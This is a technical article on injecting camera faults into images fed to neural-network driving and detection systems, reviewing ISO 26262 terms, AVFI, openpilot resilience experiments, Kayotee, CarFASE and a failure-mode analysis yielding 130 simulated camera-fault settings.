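# Camera fault injection for testing learned perception

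## Cameras, faults and what an injection experiment measures

Camera fault injection means deliberately corrupting a camera's images, as a cracked lens, a dead pixel or a lost frame would, and measuring how the system that depends on them responds. That system is usually a car that a neural network helps to drive. The network was trained on a large set of example images, and nobody specified what it should do with damaged ones, so the practical way to find out what it does is to test it on them. Waiting for real faults on the road would be slow and dangerous, so most experimenters produce them in software, on recorded street scenes or in a driving simulator.

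The path of a single frame shows where a fault can enter. Light passes through the lens and a colour filter to a sensor, which converts it into a grid of numbers. A small processor turns these into a colour picture and sends it to the driving computer. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) describes the remaining steps for Learning by Cheating, a network that drives in the open-source simulator CARLA. The network receives a picture of 384 by 160 pixels, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". On the picture it marks waypoints, the places the car should pass through. The program projects these onto the road, and a simple controller calculates the steering angle, throttle and braking force. The car then moves a little, and the camera delivers the next frame.

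Mud can block the light before it reaches the sensor. A pixel on the sensor can fail, the image processor can get the colours wrong, and the connection can deliver the frame late or lose it. These are all camera faults because the damage exists by the time the network should receive the image. A flipped bit in the memory that holds the network is a computer fault, and a braking command corrupted on its way to the brakes is a control fault, even if the result is the same crash.

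### The five parts of a camera

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into lens, camera body, Bayer filter, image sensor and image signal processor (ISP). The lens takes in light and passes it on, ideally in focus. The body holds the electronics and keeps out stray light, water and dust. A working body adds nothing to the image, but a leak can stop the camera from producing one.

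The image sensor's light-sensitive points, or photosites, measure only brightness. The Bayer filter adds colour information by covering them with a mosaic of tiny filters, arranged in two-by-two cells of two green, one red and one blue, so that each photosite receives light of only one colour. The sensor converts that light into electric charge and the charge into a number, and outputs a raw image with one number per photosite.

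The ISP turns the raw image into an ordinary one. Its main step is demosaicing, which estimates the two colours missing at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. It also reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects distortion and colour fringes from the lens, and compresses the result.

The order of the stages matters because each stage processes the errors left by earlier ones. A dead photosite gives the ISP one wrong value, which demosaicing can spread to neighbouring pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci paint a black dot on the finished image, which leaves out this effect. They analyse how each part of the camera can fail and sort the results into only two kinds, an altered image or no image.

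### Faults, errors and failures

Car makers have a fixed vocabulary for this, which comes from ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, give its three main terms. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make an item, or some element of it, fail. An error is a mismatch between the correct value or condition and the one that the system computed, observed or measured. A failure is the termination of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested itself. (An item, roughly, is the whole system that provides a function of the vehicle, such as automatic emergency braking.)

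If a stone cracks the camera lens, the crack is the fault. It draws a bright line across every image, and the incorrect pixel values along that line are an error. If the line covers a pedestrian, the network's list of objects omits that person, which is another error further down the processing chain. The car then does not brake, although it is intended to, and this is the failure. A collision follows only if the pedestrian is in the car's path and neither the pedestrian nor the car gets out of the way in time.

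ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes in its guidelines that a failure at the level of a component is a fault at the level of the item. When a camera stops delivering a usable picture, that is a failure of the camera and a fault in the braking system that uses it. This explains why Ceccarelli and Secci write of camera "failures" where others write of camera faults. Faults also differ in how long they last. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), a glossary entry that draws on the standard, lists permanent, intermittent and transient faults. A crack is permanent, a loose plug can cause an intermittent fault, and a disturbance in the electronics may cause a transient fault that spoils only one frame.

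Mud and glare fit badly into this scheme. A camera facing a low sun works as designed, but that is not enough for the conditions. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies, meaning either gaps in the specification or equipment that performs too poorly for the situation. Its scope statement expressly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Possenti and colleagues accordingly place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and environmental interference under ISO 21448.

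However, the standards are divided by cause, and the network receives only pixels, in which a smear of mud may look much like a damaged lens coating. Possenti and colleagues call both faults because both corrupt what the vehicle perceives, and "camera fault" has that broad sense from here on. The official wording may still change. ISO marks the 2022 standard as due for revision, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a new working draft of the ISO 26262 vocabulary whose comment period closed on March 3, 2026.

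### The parts of an experiment

An injection experiment needs a rule that turns a clean image into a faulty one. This rule is the fault model. If $x_t$ is the clean frame at time $t$, the network receives

$$\tilde{x}_t = \begin{cases} f(x_t;\theta) & \text{if } t_0 \le t < t_0 + d \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the fault model, $\theta$ its settings, $t_0$ the moment at which the fault begins and $d$ its duration. Blur is a simple case. One common version replaces each pixel by the average of a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels around it, so that $k$ sets the severity. At $k=1$ the image stays as it was, and at $k=25$ little detail survives.

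The experimenter also has to choose where to inject the fault. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an early fault injection tool for CARLA, intercepts the camera image between the simulator and the driving network, alters it and sends it on. It can instead delay the network's commands by a number of frames. At the simulator's 15 frames per second, a 30-frame delay means that the car acts on commands that are two seconds old.

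The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes a fault library that fixes the place and value of each injection and takes the trigger, the condition that sets it off, from a hazard analysis. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives evidence that the trigger makes a difference for faults in a network's memory. They used the same method to choose the bits each time, but flipped them either at a random moment or under a condition such as the car already closing in on the vehicle ahead. The car broke its safe following distance in 31% of simulated runs with random timing and in 42.25% with the chosen timing. The random moments came from a stretch of the drive that was already fairly risky, so a fully random start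 would presumably have caused fewer violations.

An injected fault can last for a single frame, a burst (an unbroken stretch of faulty frames), or the whole drive. For a scratched lens, the whole drive is the realistic choice.

Fault injection results need to be compared with golden runs, which are runs of the same scene with no injected fault, because driving networks also crash by themselves. In the simulator, Ceccarelli and Secci counted 4 collisions in 150 golden runs, and Zhao and colleagues found lane departures in 1% of theirs. When Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits at random, the car again left its lane in 1% of runs, so the flips did not raise the rate. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) runs 100 scenes without seeded faults, repeats them with the faults and the same random seeds, and counts only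 the crashes in excess of the first total. Subtracting totals can hide a fault's effects, because a fault that causes one new crash and prevents another leaves the count unchanged. Comparing the runs pair by pair avoids this.

The last choice is whether to measure the network's output, as with the average precision explained below, or the vehicle's behaviour. Jha and colleagues use four vehicle measures in AVFI: the share of missions completed in time, traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre, and the time from the injection to the first violation. The last of these indicates how much time a safety mechanism would have to intervene. An injection campaign is a planned set of injection runs over many faults, severities and scenes.

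### Recorded images and simulated drives

In an open-loop test, the network processes recorded images, and its outputs don't affect the next image. The usual dataset is KITTI, which contains 7,481 labelled images of street scenes recorded from a moving car around Karlsruhe. In a closed-loop test, the network drives. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from slightly too far left, and the network has to continue from that position.

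Open-loop and closed-loop tests often disagree. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) tested three steering networks both ways and found different verdicts in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios. For the network with the most disagreement, 57 of 90 scenarios looked acceptable on recorded images but unacceptable in the simulator, and none showed the reverse. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane because the small errors added up. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had already found that the open-loop test gave the more favourable result whenever the two disagreed. The percentages depend on the pass marks chosen, and the errors were the networks' ordinary ones, not the result of camera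 faults. But small errors should add up in the same way under any fault that pushes the steering slightly and steadily to one side.

For brief faults the bias can go the other way, because a test on single images counts a wrong output but misses the recovery. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected random faults into the computing of two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu. Only 1.93% of the single-bit faults led to wrong commands, and the vehicles recovered from every one of those without a safety violation. The paper gives three reasons for this masking, in which an error disappears before it reaches the vehicle's behaviour: the systems recompute everything 60 to 100 times a second, so a wrong value is soon replaced; filters smooth out sudden jumps in position estimates and commands; and many moments on the road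 are not dangerous. Such masking gives little protection against a cracked lens, because the crack affects every frame.

### Box overlap and average precision

Most open-loop tests concern object detectors, networks that draw a box around each car or pedestrian and attach a confidence to it. To decide whether a box is right, the scorer compares it with the box that a human annotator drew. The measure is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

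$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. According to *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021), the KITTI benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The car threshold is strict. If the predicted and true boxes are the same size and 100 pixels wide, but the prediction is shifted 18 pixels sideways, their IoU is 82/118, or 0.695. The detector has found the car, but the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A fault that only shifts boxes can therefore lower a detector's score substantially.

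Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If one accepts boxes of lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls, which gives a curve $p(r)$ of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) condenses the curve into one number:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{40} \sum_{r \in \{1/40,\, 2/40,\, \dots,\, 1\}} \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')$$

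The score is the average of the best precision at each recall level or any higher one, taken over 40 levels. A detector that finds every object and raises no false alarms scores 100%.

KITTI switched to this version on October 8, 2019, according to *MonoSIM* (2022). Before that, it used eleven recall levels, starting at 0. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) had identified a problem with including recall 0 and proposed the 40 levels. A single correct box with the highest confidence earns the full score at recall 0, so a detector that finds nothing else still gets 1/11, or 9.09%.

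This matters for camera faults because scores can fall very low. Ceccarelli and Secci print the 40-level formula with the zero level included, which gives it 41 terms and would let a perfect detector score 102.5%. That is probably a typo. But two of their scores for one detector, under a severe colour-fringe fault, are exactly 9.09%, or one eleventh, which suggests that the scoring tool for that detector still used eleven levels. If so, the detector found almost nothing in those two cases. Large drops remain large under either formula. AP also treats all objects in a category alike, so it cannot show whether the missed cars were parked far away or braking directly ahead.

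### Counting the possible faults

It would be reassuring to try every fault, and a short calculation rules it out. A colour image of 384 by 160 pixels has 61,440 pixels, each with three colour values of 8 bits, which makes 1,474,560 bits. At 15 frames per second, a minute of driving has 900 frames and so

$$1{,}474{,}560 \times 900 = 1{,}327{,}104{,}000$$

possible faults that flip a single bit in a single frame. Replaying the minute once for each of them would take about 2,500 years. Pairs are worse: one frame alone has more than a trillion pairs of bits. And 384 by 160 is a small picture by the standards of real cameras.

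Even a coarse list of faults can be too long to test in full. For DriveFI, the tool in their paper on machine-learning-based injection, Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 faults, each of which forced an output of a driving software module to its lowest or highest value. The list contains no image faults, which are far more numerous, but running all of it at about nine minutes per fault would still have taken 615 days.

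Campaigns get around the problem in three ways, often in combination. The first is to use structured fault models. A real camera fault rarely flips one bit in one frame. A scratch, for example, alters thousands of pixels together for weeks, and a blur model can describe a similarly widespread change with a single number. Ceccarelli and Secci cover their whole list of simulated faults with 130 settings. Applied to 480 test images, these produce 62,400 altered pictures, which one computer can easily run through a detector. However, the campaign covers only the kinds of damage its designers thought of.

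Another way is to sample faults at random from a larger set. This gives an estimate of how often a fault does harm, but it is bad at finding rare dangers. The DriveFI experiments included 5,000 random injections over several weeks, and none produced a hazard. If the trials were independent, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only hazard rates above roughly 0.06%. A rate near that limit would still matter for a car that processes many frames every second.

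The remaining way is to search, using a model or earlier results to choose what to inject next, as the testing framework FADE does with camera and lidar faults. DriveFI used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults would leave the car with less free road than it needs to stop. It picked out 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them created hazards when injected. The contrast with the random injections is large, but the two aren't directly comparable because the random ones included flips inside the processor, where much of the damage disappears early. A search can also show that a dangerous combination exists, but it reveals little about how often, if at all, a fleet would encounter it.

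Adversarial perturbations come from an extreme form of search that ignores what a camera can physically do. An attacker optimises changes to an image to deceive one particular network, usually keeping them too small for a person to notice. One attack that Piazzesi and colleagues tried on their driving agent repeatedly computes and applies the small pixel change that would most increase the network's error. Dirt on a lens is not optimised in this way, so a network may tolerate heavy dirt and still misread an image with a faint pattern computed to deceive it. Attacks can also make large changes. Another of theirs could rotate the picture by up to 160°, which is more like the effect of a camera hanging off its mount, but it is still an attack because the program chooses the rotation for its effect on the network. Computing faults differ from both camera faults and attacks because the image arrives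 intact and the damage is in the network's weights or in the processor. Piazzesi and colleagues produced such faults in the same agent by overwriting weights and intermediate values while it drove. Zhao and colleagues flipped pairs of bits in the weights, which common memory protection cannot correct, and put the number of possible pairs in one production driver-assistance system at over 53 billion. A flipped weight stays in memory and distorts the reading of every later frame, so it persists as a scratch on the lens does.

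## The first driving-simulator experiments: AVFI and openpilot

In the summer of 2018, two American university groups published tests in which they corrupted the camera images sent to a driving program and recorded what the simulated car did. A group at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign built AVFI, which intercepts images in CARLA. A group at the University of Virginia tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program that some people already used in real cars. The driving software of 2018 is long out of date, so the numerical results are only of historical interest, but later experimenters kept the methods and some of the fault models.

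### The AVFI loop

Jha and colleagues presented AVFI in a two-page paper at a workshop in Luxembourg in June 2018 and put a copy online a year later. Their setup consists of a server, which runs the simulated town, and a client, which drives the car. The server uses Unreal Engine, a program from the video game industry, to draw the streets and calculate the physics. Each pass through the loop has four steps:

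1. The server draws what a forward-facing colour camera on the car's hood would see, and sends off the picture together with the car's speed and location.
2. AVFI catches the picture, applies a fault model and passes on the altered version.
3. A neural network in the client turns the picture into a driving action. It acquired this skill by imitation learning, which means training on recorded drives until its commands resemble the driver's.
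4. The client returns the action to the server, which applies it to the car's controls and moves the car.

AVFI can inject four classes of fault. Data faults change a measurement, such as a camera image, a lidar scan or a GPS position. Hardware faults flip one or more bits in a component, hold a value fixed, or corrupt a command on its way from the network to the server. Timing faults delay, drop or reorder data. Machine learning faults add noise to the network's weights. Camera faults span several of these classes. Mud on the lens is a data fault, a lost frame is a timing fault, and a photosite stuck at one value could count as either a data or a hardware fault.

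The image experiments used five data faults. Gaussian noise adds a random number, usually a small one, to every pixel value and looks like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels white or black, as failed sensor pixels might. Solid occlusion covers part of the image with an opaque patch, and transparent occlusion uses a see-through one. The fifth fault imitates a drop of water on the lens. The paper names all five in its charts but gives no settings for them, such as noise strength or patch size.

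### What AVFI measures

A mission in AVFI is a drive between given points in the simulated town, and the mission success rate is the share completed in time. The other three measures are traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre and the time to violation. Traffic violations include leaving the lane, driving on the curb and hitting a pedestrian, a car or another object. Every accident is therefore also a violation, but a car can commit many violations without hitting anything. The success rate is useful because the figures per kilometre can understate how badly a car drives. If a fault makes the car stop permanently in the middle of the road, the car commits no further violations, and only the failed mission shows that something went wrong.

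### More variable drives and late commands

Jha and colleagues present their results in three charts. Two of them compare drives without a fault to drives with each of the five image faults, across several test scenarios. Under the image faults, both the success rate and the number of violations per kilometre varied more from scenario to scenario. They take this as a sign that the lower success rate and the higher number of violations go together. That is plausible, but a similar spread in two charts doesn't establish that the failed missions were the ones with many violations.

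The clearest result is that violations per kilometre rose steeply as AVFI delayed the network's commands for longer. It tested delays of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 frames, or up to 2 seconds, and charted the results on an axis that runs to 60 violations per kilometre.

For example, if a car drifts to the left, a 2-second delay means it keeps drifting for 2 seconds before the correction arrives. The correction then continues for 2 seconds after the car reaches the middle of the lane, because the commands are still based on images in which the car was too far left. The car swings across the lane and may swing further each time. At 36 km/h, it also travels 20 metres before it reacts to anything new.

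The delayed data here are commands, not images. If a network uses one image at a time, a late image has nearly the same effect as a late command, except that the network still receives the car's current speed. Later experiments delayed the sensor data instead. *FaultGene* (2026), for example, treats data that arrive too late for the perception module as lost frames.

The charts show that AVFI can cause violations in this one driving agent, which is roughly what the paper claims for its preliminary results. They can't show which image fault is most dangerous because, without the severities, a difference between water drops and noise may only reflect how large the drops were and how strong the noise was. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or a table of values, so readers can't calculate how much of the variation is due to chance. It also defines accidents per kilometre and time to violation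 but reports neither, so it is unclear whether the cars mostly crossed lane markings or mostly crashed.

### openpilot with a substitute lane detector

openpilot comes from the company Comma.ai and combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and in 2018 it relied mainly on radar to do so. Lane keeping finds the lane markings in the camera image and steers the car between them. With some extra hardware, the program could then operate the gas, brakes and steering of certain Honda, Acura and Toyota models.

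Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, ran openpilot's control software on a PC. Comma.ai had not released openpilot's vision network, and the simulator that came with openpilot had no camera and assumed an endless straight lane with the car always in the middle. The researchers therefore wrote their own lane detector and fed it recorded video from the Caltech lanes dataset at 20 frames per second. The detector computes the direction of the edges in each patch of the image, and a small neural network with ten hidden nodes uses this to classify whether the patch contains a lane marking. When the simulated car moved sideways, the program shifted the recorded frame sideways to match.

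This only partly closes the loop. The picture follows the car's sideways movement, but the view doesn't turn when the car does, and the simulated vehicle ahead doesn't appear in the recorded street. The camera results are for a substitute lane detector connected to openpilot's real steering control, so they provide little evidence of how openpilot's own network would have handled the same images.

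### Choosing the moment by hazard analysis

Rubaiyat and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous moments to start their faults, since many arbitrarily chosen moments would be harmless. STPA is a method from safety engineering that works backwards from accidents to the commands that could cause them.

The analysis begins with the accidents openpilot should avoid and the hazard that precedes each. The car can hit the vehicle ahead after getting too close to it, cause a traffic jam or a collision from behind by stopping when nothing is in front of it, or hit something at the side after leaving its lane. The analyst then considers each command, such as accelerating or braking. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time.

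Whether a command is unsafe depends on the situation, which Rubaiyat and colleagues describe with two quantities. The headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, and they set the safe minimum at about 2 to 3 seconds. The relative speed is the car's own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead, so a positive value means that the car is catching up. This gives four situations:

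| Headway time | Catching up? | Unsafe behaviour | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | No | None | None |
| Too short | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake | Too close |
| Long enough | No | Braking, or failing to accelerate | Needless stop |
| Long enough | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake | Too close |

If the car drives at 60 mph, or about 27 metres per second, 50 metres behind a vehicle doing 40 mph, the headway time is about 1.9 seconds and the gap shrinks by 9 metres every second. Accelerating would be dangerous at this point, so this is when to inject a fault that might cause it. The injector monitors both quantities, starts the fault when they meet the condition and stops it when they no longer do. In the comparison campaign, the fault started at a random time and lasted until the end of the run.

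In all five driving scenarios, the car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle. That vehicle held 40 mph, held 25 mph, sped up and then slowed down, slowed down and then sped up, or slowed to a stop. The campaign with chosen timing had 1,128 runs of each scenario, or 5,640 in total, and the random campaign had the same number. A run took about four and a half minutes, so each campaign needed more than 17 days of computing. The runs also included faults in the radar and in the car's speed and steering sensors.

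### What the camera faults did

Rubaiyat and colleagues consider a fault activated once its starting condition is met and it has corrupted the data. The table gives the hazards per activated fault for the main camera faults. With random timing, every fault was activated.

| Fault | Change to the input | Hazards, chosen timing | Hazards, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Up to 10,000 streaks, lower contrast, some blur | 130 of 140 (92.9%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
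| Snow | Blurred white blocks over haze | 57 of 140 (40.7%) | 56 of 200 (28.0%) |
| Mud or snow on the camera | Dark blobs with a radius of 5 to 50 pixels | 72 of 140 (51.4%) | 74 of 200 (37.0%) |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 1.2 to 3 | 78 of 139 (56.1%) | 87 of 200 (43.5%) |
| Fog | Blurred noise, lower contrast | 0 of 139 | 1 of 200 |
| Brightness | Pixel values raised by 10 to 100 | 0 of 140 | 1 of 200 |
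| Blur | Filters of at most 7 by 7 pixels | 0 of 126 | 1 of 180 |
| Camera unavailable | No more data from the vision module | 12 of 18 (66.7%) | 6 of 20 (30.0%) |
| Wrong lane positions | Random errors in the detector's output | 539 of 540 (99.8%) | 470 of 600 (78.3%) |

The lane detector probably explains much of this pattern. It detects edges, and adding the same amount to every pixel leaves most edges unchanged. Rain streaks create new edges, and blobs hide real ones. A strong increase in contrast can turn both the road and the markings fully white, which erases the edge between them. Blur was harmless, but the largest filter covered only 7 by 7 pixels, so that result applies only to mild blur. The ranking of these faults could be quite different for a deep network trained on millions of images.

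The last row doesn't depend on the substitute detector, because the injector overwrote the detector's output. openpilot's steering control followed the false lane positions out of the lane almost every time, so no later component caught the error. In some of these runs, the car also hit the vehicle ahead while steering back toward its lane.

By contrast, corrupting the distance reported by the vision module caused no hazards in 557 runs with chosen timing or 980 with random timing, because the cruise control took the distance from the radar. This protection depended on the radar being intact. When the injector corrupted the distance from both sensors, hazards followed in 152 of 557 runs with chosen timing, which the paper attributes mainly to the radar data.

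openpilot often failed to warn the driver. Across all fault types, it gave no alert in 402 of the 1,316 hazardous runs with chosen timing, or 30.5%. With random timing the share was 877 of 1,634, or 53.7%. Where it did give an alert, the hazard followed between 2.71 and 6.08 seconds later, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with an average human reaction time of 1.8 seconds and conclude that drivers generally have enough time. However, the figures are averages, so individual warnings may have come much later. When the camera data stopped altogether, openpilot alerted the driver and switched off its control, but did not slow the car down.

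In a more recent test of openpilot, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) deceived the program with printed patterns, which are attacks rather than camera faults. The program often failed to detect a vehicle close in front. Basic safety mechanisms and human intervention sometimes prevented more accidents than a machine-learning defence did. Attacks on the steering remained hard to counter, though highly alert drivers prevented notably more of the accidents.

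### Did the chosen timing help?

According to Rubaiyat and colleagues, STPA makes fault injection more effective. This holds per activated fault, since 3,678 faults timed using STPA caused 1,316 hazards (35.8%), while 5,640 randomly timed faults caused 1,634 (29.0%). But the STPA campaign found 318 fewer hazards than the random one in the same number of runs. In 1,962 of its runs, the condition for injecting a fault never came true, so no fault was injected. Rubaiyat and colleagues report these totals and call for larger experiments. At four and a half minutes each, the runs without a fault took about 147 hours. The method would save time only if the experimenter could recognise such runs beforehand and skip them.

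The advantage per activated fault also depends on which faults became active. The false lane positions, which nearly always caused a hazard, became active in 90% of their runs, while the radar's much less dangerous "ghost vehicle" fault became active in only 25%. The chosen timing therefore produced a more harmful mix of faults. With the random campaign's mix and the same hazard rate for each fault type, the overall rate would fall from 35.8% to about 31.4%, slightly above the random campaign's 29.0%.

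The chosen timing did better than random timing on most of the camera faults in the table, possibly because it gave the faults more time to act. The conditions in the paper concern the vehicle ahead, but the camera faults mainly made the car leave its lane, which takes time and can happen with no other vehicle nearby. A fault with a random start may begin so late that the run ends first, and Rubaiyat and colleagues mention that such faults may not get enough chance to take effect. The condition of catching up with a slower vehicle can be true from the start of a run, so a fault tied to it can begin early. To separate the effect of the conditions from that of the extra time, one would have to compare faults that begin equally early and last equally long.

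Zhao and colleagues came closer to a fair test in 2026, although they corrupted network weights instead of images. They ran openpilot's own network in CARLA and added a condition that allowed steering faults only when the car was close to a lane boundary and driving fast enough. Compared with random timing, chosen timing raised collisions with the vehicle ahead only from 21.5% to 24.5% of runs. Violations of the safe following distance increased more, and the average time until the first hazard fell from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds. When they flipped randomly selected bits, the car violated the safe following distance in 0.5% of runs with either timing. Good timing can evidently worsen only faults that are already harmful.

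### Kayotee and CarFASE

In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) criticized the experiments of 2018, including AVFI, which several of them had built. They called the driving systems in CARLA and openpilot "overly simplistic", with too few sensors to represent a production car, and said the earlier studies could not trace how an error spreads or disappears. Their new tool, also called Kayotee, tested a proprietary Nvidia driving system in Nvidia's own simulator. It kept AVFI's Gaussian noise and occlusion for camera frames and added bit flips in the processors. It could also corrupt the output of individual software modules, for example by making a detected object disappear.

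To trace an error, one has to know what counts as normal, and two runs of the same scene in a closed loop are never quite identical. Kayotee therefore uses many golden runs and records the range of each value, such as the position of a detected object or the steering command. If every value in a run with a fault stays within its range, the fault counts as masked. Otherwise the tool checks how far the error got: whether it crashed the software, silently changed a value inside it, changed a command to the car, or led to a breach of safety. One such breach occurs when the distance to a possible collision is shorter than the stopping distance

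$$D_s = D_p + D_r + D_b$$

where $D_p$ is the distance the car covers before the system recognises the danger, $D_r$ the distance until the brakes respond and $D_b$ the braking distance. At 55 mph, braking alone takes at least 64 metres. For a computer, recognition takes at most the time of one frame according to the paper, which at 15 frames per second adds 1.6 metres. This assumes a working camera. If the frames fail to arrive for one second, the car covers about 25 metres more before it can recognise anything new. A fault can thus use up the safety margin without causing a collision, and Kayotee would register the breach where a count of crashes would miss it.

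The paper contains no results from the Nvidia system because the company's restrictions prevented the group from publishing them. Numbers for industrial systems came from DriveFI, the Bayesian tool by Jha and colleagues, and later from FADE, which Tian and colleagues tested on Baidu's Apollo driving system.

*CarFASE* (Maleki, Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) combined the two lines of work from 2018 by running openpilot in CARLA. It injected salt-and-pepper noise, which AVFI had used, and changes in brightness, which had caused almost no hazards in the Virginia tests. CARLA draws each new frame from the car's actual position and direction, whereas the shifted Caltech recordings could only approximate that view.

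## Camera failures tested on six object detectors

The experimenters of 2018 corrupted images in a few ways that seemed plausible to them, such as rain, noise or an opaque patch. To make a complete list, Ceccarelli and Secci, at the University of Florence, went through the parts of a vehicle camera and wrote down how each can fail. They turned most of these failures into code and measured how much the altered images lowered the scores of six object detectors. In their first paper, from 2020, they ran tests only in a driving simulator. They added the detector tests in an extended version, which they submitted to a journal in December 2020 and which appeared online in March 2022.

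All six detectors are now old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The list of failures has remained more useful. According to Possenti and colleagues, Tian and colleagues used it to develop FADE.

### From camera parts to a list of failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a routine method in reliability engineering. A failure mode is one particular way in which a part can fail. The analysis has four steps:

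1. List the failure modes of every part.
2. Work out what causes each one and what it does to the whole product.
3. Rank them by risk, which combines how likely a failure is with how serious its consequences are.
4. Correct the ones with the highest risk.

Ceccarelli and Secci carried out the first two steps for the lens, camera body, Bayer filter, image sensor and ISP, and then searched the literature for failures they had missed. Each entry in their list records what goes into the part, what comes out and how this affects the image. The list has 26 failures:

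| Part | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, failed vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, heat, sand, ice, water, salt water, wind |
| Camera body | Electrical overload |
| Bayer filter | Missing filter |
| Image sensor | Banding, bright lines, dead pixels, spots |
| ISP | No response, no demosaicing, no noise reduction, no sharpening, no correction of lens distortion, no correction of chromatic aberration |

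Flare is a row of coloured spots that appears when a strong light reflects inside the lens. Banding covers the image with parallel stripes. Chromatic aberration is colour fringing caused by the lens bending each colour slightly differently.

Some of these names describe a cause, such as heat, and others describe an appearance, such as blur. Heat can alter the image in many ways, and blur can come from an out-of-focus lens or a broken vibration damper. This is natural for a method that starts from the camera's parts, but it means the 26 failures do not correspond one-to-one with kinds of image.

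Ceccarelli and Secci left out the risk ranking because they had no reference data to support credible ratings. They offer their experiments as a partial substitute. The experiments measure how much harm a failure does once it happens, but risk also depends on how often it happens. A detector might miss nearly every car when the ISP stops correcting colour fringes, but most vehicles may never have that failure. Rain could lower the detector's score far less and still lead to more missed cars, because lenses get wet so often.

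They found an existing remedy for almost every failure on the list. Circuits can detect dead pixels, heaters can keep a lens free of moisture, and software can remove raindrops from a picture. They found no approach that covered the whole list. Some failures are much easier to notice than to repair. For example, a program can recognise a fully black image, but it cannot recover the scene.

### Turning the list into 130 settings

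Ceccarelli and Secci did not write separate code for 11 of the 26 failures. Failed vibration reduction looks like blur, and spots on the sensor look like dirt, both of which are already on the list. Electrical overload, water and an unresponsive ISP usually leave no image to test. Heat, sand and salt water have no single typical appearance. Lens distortion matters only for wide-angle lenses, which KITTI's cameras do not have. They dropped the remaining two, bright lines and wind damage, because they believed them to be very rare, although they had no data on how probable the failures were.

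They simulated the other 15 failures with the following settings:

| Failure | Change to the image | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Overlaid pictures | 36 |
| Blur | Average over squares of 1 by 1 to 25 by 25 pixels | 25 |
| Broken lens | Overlaid pictures of scratches | 16 |
| Brightness | Pixel values multiplied by 0 to 15 | 10 |
| No noise reduction | Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.2 to 5 | 10 |
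| Dead pixels | 1, 50, 200 or 500 black pixels, one black line, or three | 6 |
| No sharpening | Sharpness factor from 0 down to −5 | 6 |
| Rain | Overlaid pictures of drops on the lens | 5 |
| Ice | Overlaid pictures | 4 |
| Chromatic aberration | Two strengths, each with and without blur | 4 |
| Condensation | Overlaid pictures | 3 |
| Banding | Overlaid pictures of dark stripes | 2 |
| Flare | Coloured spots at a random position and angle | 1 |
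| Missing Bayer filter | Colours removed | 1 |
| No demosaicing | Each pixel split into separate colours | 1 |

The total of 130 includes the weakest blur, which changes nothing. In the brightness tests, a factor of 1 would leave the image unchanged. A factor of 15 raises every colour value above 17 to the maximum of 255, which makes the image almost entirely white.

Overlays account for 66 of the 130 settings. If $x$ is a pixel of the street scene and $o$ the matching pixel of the overlay, the result is

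$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,o$$

where $\alpha$ is the opacity. A picture of raindrops can have its own opacity at each point, so that the road shows between the drops. For overlays without transparency, the experimenter chooses one value for the whole picture. Secci and Ceccarelli published example scripts in a code collection called *Python Image Failures*, which uses an opacity of 0.35 for a broken lens, 0.2 for ice, and 0.02 or 0.05 for banding. The campaign may have used other values, but someone had to choose them, and no measurement of a real lens determined the choice.

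### The detectors and their test images

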